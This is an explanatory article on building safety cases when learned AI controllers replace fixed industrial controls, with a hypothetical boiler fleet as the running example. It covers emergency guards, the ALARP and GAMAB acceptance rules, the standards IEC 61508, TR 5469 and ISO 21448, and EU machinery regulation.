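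Its designers also kept it within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Google reported the 30% figure itself, and a comparison with an earlier period can also reflect changes in the weather or the computing load. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports smaller savings from a later test in other companies' buildings, about 9% at one site and 13% at another.

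### Advice from security agencies

Official guidance now recommends much the same arrangement. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary advice for owners of critical infrastructure from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight partners, representing seven countries in all. "Operational technology" means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the valves in a waterworks.

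The agencies advise owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. They say owners who use AI should be able to return any process to traditional automation or manual control, and should set thresholds for doing so. Owners should also limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The agencies add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The ENEOS policy follows the advice about fallback but has more autonomy than the agencies recommend by default, since nobody approves each valve movement.

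CISA also states that adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new failure states, and asks operators to include these in their safety procedures. Operators can't include them all if nobody can list what triggers them. But the procedures mainly need to cover how to bypass or replace the AI, and one procedure can work for many triggers. The boiler's owner could write "if the building falls below 16 °C, return to the old firing-rate control" without knowing why the policy had let it get cold.

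With that rule and the pressure cut-out in place, $k$, the relative cost of an unlisted failure, would be close to 1 for the boiler policy. Its five failures a year would then cost about 5, compared with 10 for the fixed controls. The premise that guarding can't remove the cost of unlisted failures is therefore false for a boiler, as long as the owner keeps the old controller working and retains people who know how to run it.

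### What a guard costs

Keeping two controllers is expensive, and a guard also sometimes acts when it shouldn't. Suppose a robotaxi gets into real danger once in 100,000 miles, and its emergency brake always prevents the collision. That saves ten collisions per million miles. Suppose the brake also acts needlessly once in 1,000 miles, and one needless stop in 1,000 leads to a collision from behind. This adds one collision per million miles, so the guard still prevents far more collisions than it causes, although 99% of its stops are needless. If it acted needlessly once in 50 miles, it would cause 20 collisions per million miles, twice as many as it prevents.

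Needless trips can also lead engineers to weaken the guard. According to the NTSB's investigation of the 2018 crash, Uber's developers worried about false alarms, so their software delayed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard. For the car in the braking example, an extra second would raise the distance needed to stop from 50 m to 70 m.

The learned policy may also have to give up good actions. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a car's main system may have to reject a safe and efficient manoeuvre because a sensitive emergency brake would react to it.

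A guard provides less protection if the controller relies on it more often. Suppose an emergency brake, like the boiler's cut-out, fails one in every 200 times it is needed. If the controller needs it once a month instead of once a year, the brake will fail to prevent a collision about once in 17 years instead of once in 200. An owner who replaces the controller and keeps the old guard therefore needs to know how often the new controller will need it. Owners can measure this fairly quickly, because interventions are much more common than accidents.

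### Where nobody can write a guard

A guard needs a limit that someone can state, a trustworthy measurement of how close the machine is to that limit, and a safe action to take when the machine reaches it. Boilers and distillation columns usually have all three, but many other systems lack at least one.

Waymo's robotaxis had no easy measurement for a fixed guard to check. The rule for school buses is simple to state, but a guard that enforced it would need trained perception to recognise flashing lights and a stop arm. For closed freeway lanes, it is also hard to choose a safe action, because a car that stops dead on a freeway may cause a crash. Aircraft can't stop in flight, so their guards need a second controller that can fly.

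Sometimes a limit protects against only one kind of harm. A cap on a morphine pump can prevent an overdose, but it can't ensure that the patient gets enough pain relief. If a learned policy controlled the pump, a second guard that raised low doses would need a measure of pain, and a patient who is asleep or confused may be unable to report it.

Often nobody can state a limit for an AI agent that does office work. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that for tasks such as research and correspondence, it isn't easy to specify or check what counts as correct. Simple software can still limit some of the damage. For example, it could limit an agent to 50 refunds a day of at most $100 each. The software couldn't check whether a customer deserved a refund, but it would limit wrongful refunds to $5,000 a day. Setting such a cap is much harder for a misleading email, because the harm depends on what the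 recipient does next.

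## How a safety case should compare the old mechanism with the new

An owner or regulator has to decide whether the evidence from tests and guards justifies replacing the old mechanism with a learned policy. The usual rules for this decision mostly compare totals, so a new system can pass even if it fails in different ways from the old one or injures different people.

### Three acceptance rules

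British safety law requires owners to make risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). Since a coal-mining case in 1949, they have had to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Under this rule, owners compare each extra measure with the harm it would prevent, not the new system with the old one. A change in the kind of failure therefore matters only if it makes some extra measure worthwhile. It often does, because one obvious measure is to keep the old mechanism as a guard, but engineers who have overlooked a failure will also overlook the benefit of guarding against it.

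France has used a different rule for railways, *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "overall at least as good". Under this rule, a new system may carry no more total risk than a comparable existing one. For driverless cars, a German government ethics commission proposed a similar test in 2017, usually called a *positive risk balance*. Under it, regulators should license the cars only if they cause less harm than human drivers.

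In their usual form, neither of these rules accounts for a change in the kind of failure when the total falls. Suppose a fleet's old boiler controls injure nine tenants and one maintenance worker a year, and a learned policy would injure three of each. Injuries fall from ten to six, so the policy passes, although the risk to workers triples. An assessor could apply either rule to each group separately, and the policy would fail. Applying it to each failure mode separately would be too strict, because almost any new machine can fail in some way that the old one couldn't.

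A more useful comparison splits the total into its parts. Let $R$ be the number of old failures a year that the replacement prevents, $a$ the number of new failures of listed kinds, and $b$ the number of new unlisted ones. If an unlisted failure costs $k$ times as much as a listed one, the replacement reduces the total cost only when

$$R > a + k\,b$$

In the hypothetical boiler fleet, suppose the policy prevents eight of the fixed controls' ten yearly failures and adds three of its own, of which 2.5 are unlisted. The condition is then $8 > 0.5 + 2.5k$, so $k$ must be below 3. An assessor who knows only that the yearly total fell from ten failures to five can't make this calculation.

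### The entry on AI in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions, does not rule out AI altogether, though engineers sometimes describe it that way. Its part on software contains a table that grades design techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), and one entry reads "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to Braband and Schäbe's *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), this technique is graded "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. At SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021), the standard neither recommends the technique nor advises against it. Engineers can still use a technique graded "not recommended", but they are expected to explain why and get the assessor's agreement.

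People also disagree about what the entry covers. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, applies it to AI in general. Braband and Schäbe, of Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, think it concerns only AI that corrects faults in a control system. The next entry in the table is about systems that reconfigure themselves while running, and a trained controller would be a feature of the system, not a reaction to its faults. The wording supports this narrower reading. Under it, trained controllers have no specific rule, but they still have to meet the standard's general requirements for preventing systematic failures.

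Braband and Schäbe suggest giving the trained part a share of the failures that the standard allows for hardware. If a safety function may fail on one demand in 100, and its sensors and valve account for one in 200, the trained part may fail on another one in 200. This is a sensible use of a measured rate, but it treats the trained part's failures as random. They are systematic, so an unusual winter could suddenly change their rate.

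### Inside or outside the safety function

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed AI more directly in a 2024 technical report, TR 5469. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469 gives advice, not requirements. One of its example schemes sorts uses of AI by how closely they affect a safety function. The boiler examples in the table were added for this report and do not come from TR 5469.

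| Level | Role of the AI | Example on a boiler |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety function | A policy replaces the pressure cut-out |
| A2 | Works within the safety function but can't make its decisions | A network checks the cut-out for signs of sticking |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development | A program suggests settings for the cut-out |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A policy runs the burner, with a fixed cut-out above it |
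| D | Can't affect the safety function | A program forecasts the gas bill |

The document's example of level C is a controller that changes how often the safety system has to act. The AI may keep learning in service only at level D. A policy that runs the burner would fall under level C, so it would have to be frozen even if the cut-out stayed.

The scheme also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows of adequate methods for class III. The code libraries that run a neural network may belong to class I, but a deep-learning model is more likely to be in class II or III. There is no accepted way to justify using a class III model, even at level C, so an owner can't skip analysing the policy just because there is a cut-out.

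According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the entry on AI in IEC 61508 is under review. The 61508 Association expects the third edition of the standard in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Part 3, on software, had reached the final-draft stage by June (IEC), and voting on the final draft of part 1 closed on November 13, 2026 (IEC, 2026).

A draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* replaces the general term "AI" with the three classes. Another BSI draft applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software together with extra requirements from a new specification, TS 22440. That would give some trained components a recognised route to approval for the first time, but not those in class III.

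TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469 and will contain requirements instead of advice. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the scope of part 1 includes AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect a system controlled by AI. ISO/IEC reports that committee voting on part 3, a collection of examples, closed in April 2026.

### Rules for vehicles and machinery

The carmakers' standard ISO 21448 (2022) comes closer to the distinction between listed and unlisted failures. It concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. It divides driving scenarios into four areas according to whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers reduce the known hazardous area by improving the design or restricting where the car drives. They reduce the unknown hazardous area by searching for scenarios, which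 moves whatever they find into the known area. A flooded road that a car slows for but still enters is in the unknown area until someone finds the problem. Manufacturers then have to argue that the risk left in both hazardous areas is acceptable, using any of the three acceptance rules.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including how to choose training data and monitor a model after release. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires the developer of a driverless vehicle to produce a safety case and lists the topics it must cover. Braband and Schäbe found that the 2019 draft set out what developers should argue but not how to argue it. The draft also warned that conforming to the standard would not guarantee a safe vehicle.

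The EU Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that an outside body must assess six categories of high-risk machinery. Two of these concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", either in separate safety components or built into a machine. The wording clearly covers a controller that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear whether it covers one that is frozen before deployment.

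A later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI from applying directly to machinery from July 27, 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. Until then, machines must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements, and manufacturers may follow standards written for the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the change because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards.

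The introduction to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also states that AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation doesn't fulfil a safety function. The provider determines the intended purpose. This is reasonable for a policy that adjusts a flame below a working cut-out, but an owner might later remove the cut-out and leave the policy's description unchanged. A safety case should therefore classify a policy by what depends on it and not by what its vendor calls it. (Steam boilers come mainly under separate EU rules for pressure equipment.)

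### Claims, arguments and evidence

Several groups have concluded that existing standards need to be supplemented with a safety case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that fixed rules, which assign a safety integrity level and then a matching set of measures, hardly work for machine learning, and that developers should instead make the case that the measures they chose are sufficient for their system. The IET, a British engineering institution, reached a similar view in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), because the methods used to build AI differ so much from those that safety standards recommend. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, compare a safety case to an argument in a court of law.

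A safety case contains claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. For the boiler's cut-out, a claim might be that it fails on no more than one demand in 200. The evidence is the failure rate of its parts and a record of yearly tests. The argument is the formula $\lambda\tau/2$ and the assumption that each test finds every dangerous failure. When the assumption is written out, a reviewer can ask whether the inspector raised the pressure or only checked the contacts.

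A recorded doubt of this kind is called a *defeater*. Some defeaters, such as a log entry showing that a burner fired past 10 psig, suggest that a claim is false. Others weaken the evidence for a claim that may still be true, as the incomplete pressure test would. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, developers keep defeaters in the safety case along with whatever resolved them. If they can't resolve one, they must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

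Assurance 2.0 also calls for judging how well each piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. Suppose a faulty policy would fire the boiler when it shouldn't about once in 1,000 hours. It would have a 90% chance of passing a 100-hour trial. Suppose also that a targeted search would miss the fault only 10% of the time. A reviewer who starts with even odds that the policy is sound should be about 52% confident after a clean trial but 91% confident after a clean search. Adding more evidence like the short trial would do little to strengthen the safety case.

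In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a safety-case method for trained components. Developers start with a safety requirement for the whole system and work out what the trained component must do to meet it. They then argue that the training data, the training process, the tests and the installation are each good enough for that requirement. For the boiler, they would have to explain why data from two mild winters is enough for a building that must stay warm in a harsh one. The researchers designed AMLAS mainly for networks trained on labelled examples, so a policy that learned by trial and error would also need an argument about its reward and its simulator.

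A safety case can also become wrong after the system enters service. UL 4600 uses *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim still holds. Suppose the owner claims that a learned policy won't need the cut-out more than once a year per boiler. In a trial on 20 boilers, the indicator could be the total number of high-limit trips, with a threshold of 30 a year. If the claim were true, the count would exceed 30 by chance only about 1% of the time. A policy that needed the cut-out every month on each boiler would exceed the threshold in less than two months.

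### Confirmation bias

A developer who has to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. Leveson made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and recommended that analysts try instead to show that the system is unsafe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", without making this clear to its customer.

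The Nimrod was an old design, so the assumption favoured the familiar system. When a learned policy replaces old controls, the bias can favour either one. A vendor may look only for the policy's benefits, while an owner who distrusts AI may examine the policy closely but accept the old controls on reputation. Tuning one controller more carefully than the other can also bias the comparison, as it did in the early comparisons of drone controllers.

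Recording defeaters helps only if someone is motivated to find them. The owner should fund a separate team to try to make the policy fail, and its members should lose nothing if they succeed. The owner should also decide before the trial which results would stop the replacement. Otherwise, people who have paid for the new system can explain away each bad result. These precautions seem sensible, but there is little experimental evidence that safety cases, with or without them, reduce accidents.

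### A safety case for 200 boilers

Suppose the hypothetical fleet has 200 boilers, and each of its ten failures a year leaves a building cold. The owner wants a learned policy to decide when to run each burner and how high to fire it. The table gives seven claims a safety case for the change should contain. The numbers are illustrative, and the owner should set the actual ones before the trial begins.

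| Claim | Evidence | Result that should stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed controls fail ten times a year, nearly always in listed ways | Five years of repair logs, sorted against the old list of failure modes | They fail five times a year or less once properly tuned |
| The policy prevents eight of those ten failures | Replays of logged failures, then a winter's trial on 20 boilers | It prevents too few to satisfy $R > a + kb$ |
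| The search found most of the policy's new failures | Records of who searched, by what methods and for how long | New kinds of failure still appear as fast at the end as at the start |
| No unlisted failure can do worse than leave a building cold for a few hours | Tests with deliberately bad commands | Pressure passes the high limit, or a building stays cold |
| Staff will notice a failure in time | Faults introduced without warning | Staff or alarms miss more than one in ten |
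| One trigger can't disable more boilers than the crews can handle | Simulation of the whole fleet on the coldest nights recorded | More than 50 boilers need a repair crew on one day |
| The old controller can take over at any time | Surprise drills on every shift | A drill fails, or nobody present can run the old controller |

The claim about the old controls is easy to neglect because people think they already know how those controls behave. The logs have to include needless shutdowns and bypasses with jumper wires as well as broken parts. The safety case should also check whether each failure was on the list of known failure modes when it occurred, since even a small share of unlisted failures could remove the fixed controls' advantage. The owner should retune the old controls before measuring them, because badly chosen gains would make any replacement look good.

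Finding new failures requires several methods. In a HAZOP workshop, engineers and operators can ask what would happen if each command came too late, too high or not at all. The technical report on AI and safety suggests a similar analysis of the training process. A falsification program can then search for combinations of weather, load and sensor drift that make the policy fail.

To find out how good the search is, the owner can have someone plant faults in copies of the policy. If ten copies each have one hidden trigger and the searchers find eight, they probably miss about a fifth of similar faults. The estimate is rough, because ten is a small sample and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. It is still much more informative than a statement that the search found nothing.

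Engineers can limit the harm from unlisted failures without analysing how the policy works. They first replace the policy with a program that always calls for full fire, and check that the cut-out stops the burner at 10 psig. Next they use a program that never lights the burner, and check that the building returns to its old controller at 16 °C. They should repeat the tests with random commands and with rapid switching between the two controllers, which caused new failures in the simulated fuel system. If the boiler passes, the limit on harm holds even for failures whose triggers nobody has found, as long as the cut-out and the thermometer work.

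The main reason to introduce the policy in stages is that the boilers running it could fail together. The crews can repair 50 boilers a day, so after the trial on 20 the owner could run the policy on 50 for a full winter before extending it to the rest. The other 150 would keep their old controllers, so that engineers could compare the two in the same weather. Each retrained version should go through the same stages, perhaps faster if engineers can show that little has changed.

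### Keeping or removing the cut-out

If the fixed cut-out stays and the old controller remains available, the owner has a good case for the policy, because $k$ is then close to 1 and the policy fails half as often. The change passes all three acceptance rules, provided no group of people is worse off and the policy doesn't need the cut-out more often than the old controls did. The high-limit trips in the trial would test the second condition within a year.

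The safety case is very different if the policy replaces the cut-out as well. The operating control let the pressure run away about once a year on each boiler, and the cut-out failed one time in 200. Across 200 boilers, the pressure passed the limit unchecked about once a year, and the relief valve had to open. If one policy does both jobs, whatever makes it fire the burner when it shouldn't, such as a drifting pressure sensor, may also keep it from shutting the burner off. If the policy let the pressure run away as often as the operating control did, the relief valves would have to open about 200 times a year.

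To match the old system, the policy could let the pressure run away only once in 200 years on each boiler. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 600 boiler-years without an incident. The whole fleet would reach that total in three years, but the record would cover only three winters. The safest way to collect the evidence is to leave the cut-outs in place and count how often they have to act.

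If the record were perfect and the policy really did match the old system, the policy would pass GAMAB without any cut-outs but might still fail ALARP. Suppose a relief valve sticks one time in 1,000, a burst boiler does $10 million of harm, and keeping the cut-outs costs $20,000 a year across the fleet, including needless shutdowns. With one dangerous rise in pressure a year across the fleet, the cut-outs would prevent about $10,000 of expected harm a year. Spending twice the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the owner would have to keep them. If the policy really let the pressure run away once every ten years on each boiler, the cut-outs would prevent about $200,000 of expected harm a year.

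Under the scheme in TR 5469, the policy would move from level C to level A1. The cut-out's failure rate was within SIL 2, and at that level the 2010 standard lists AI as "not recommended", if its entry on AI is read broadly. Many American boiler codes require a separate high-limit control anyway. A small trained cut-out that read only the pressure would be much easier to defend, because engineers could check its response to every possible reading. But it would do the same job as a switch set at 10 psig, so the owner would have no reason to buy it.
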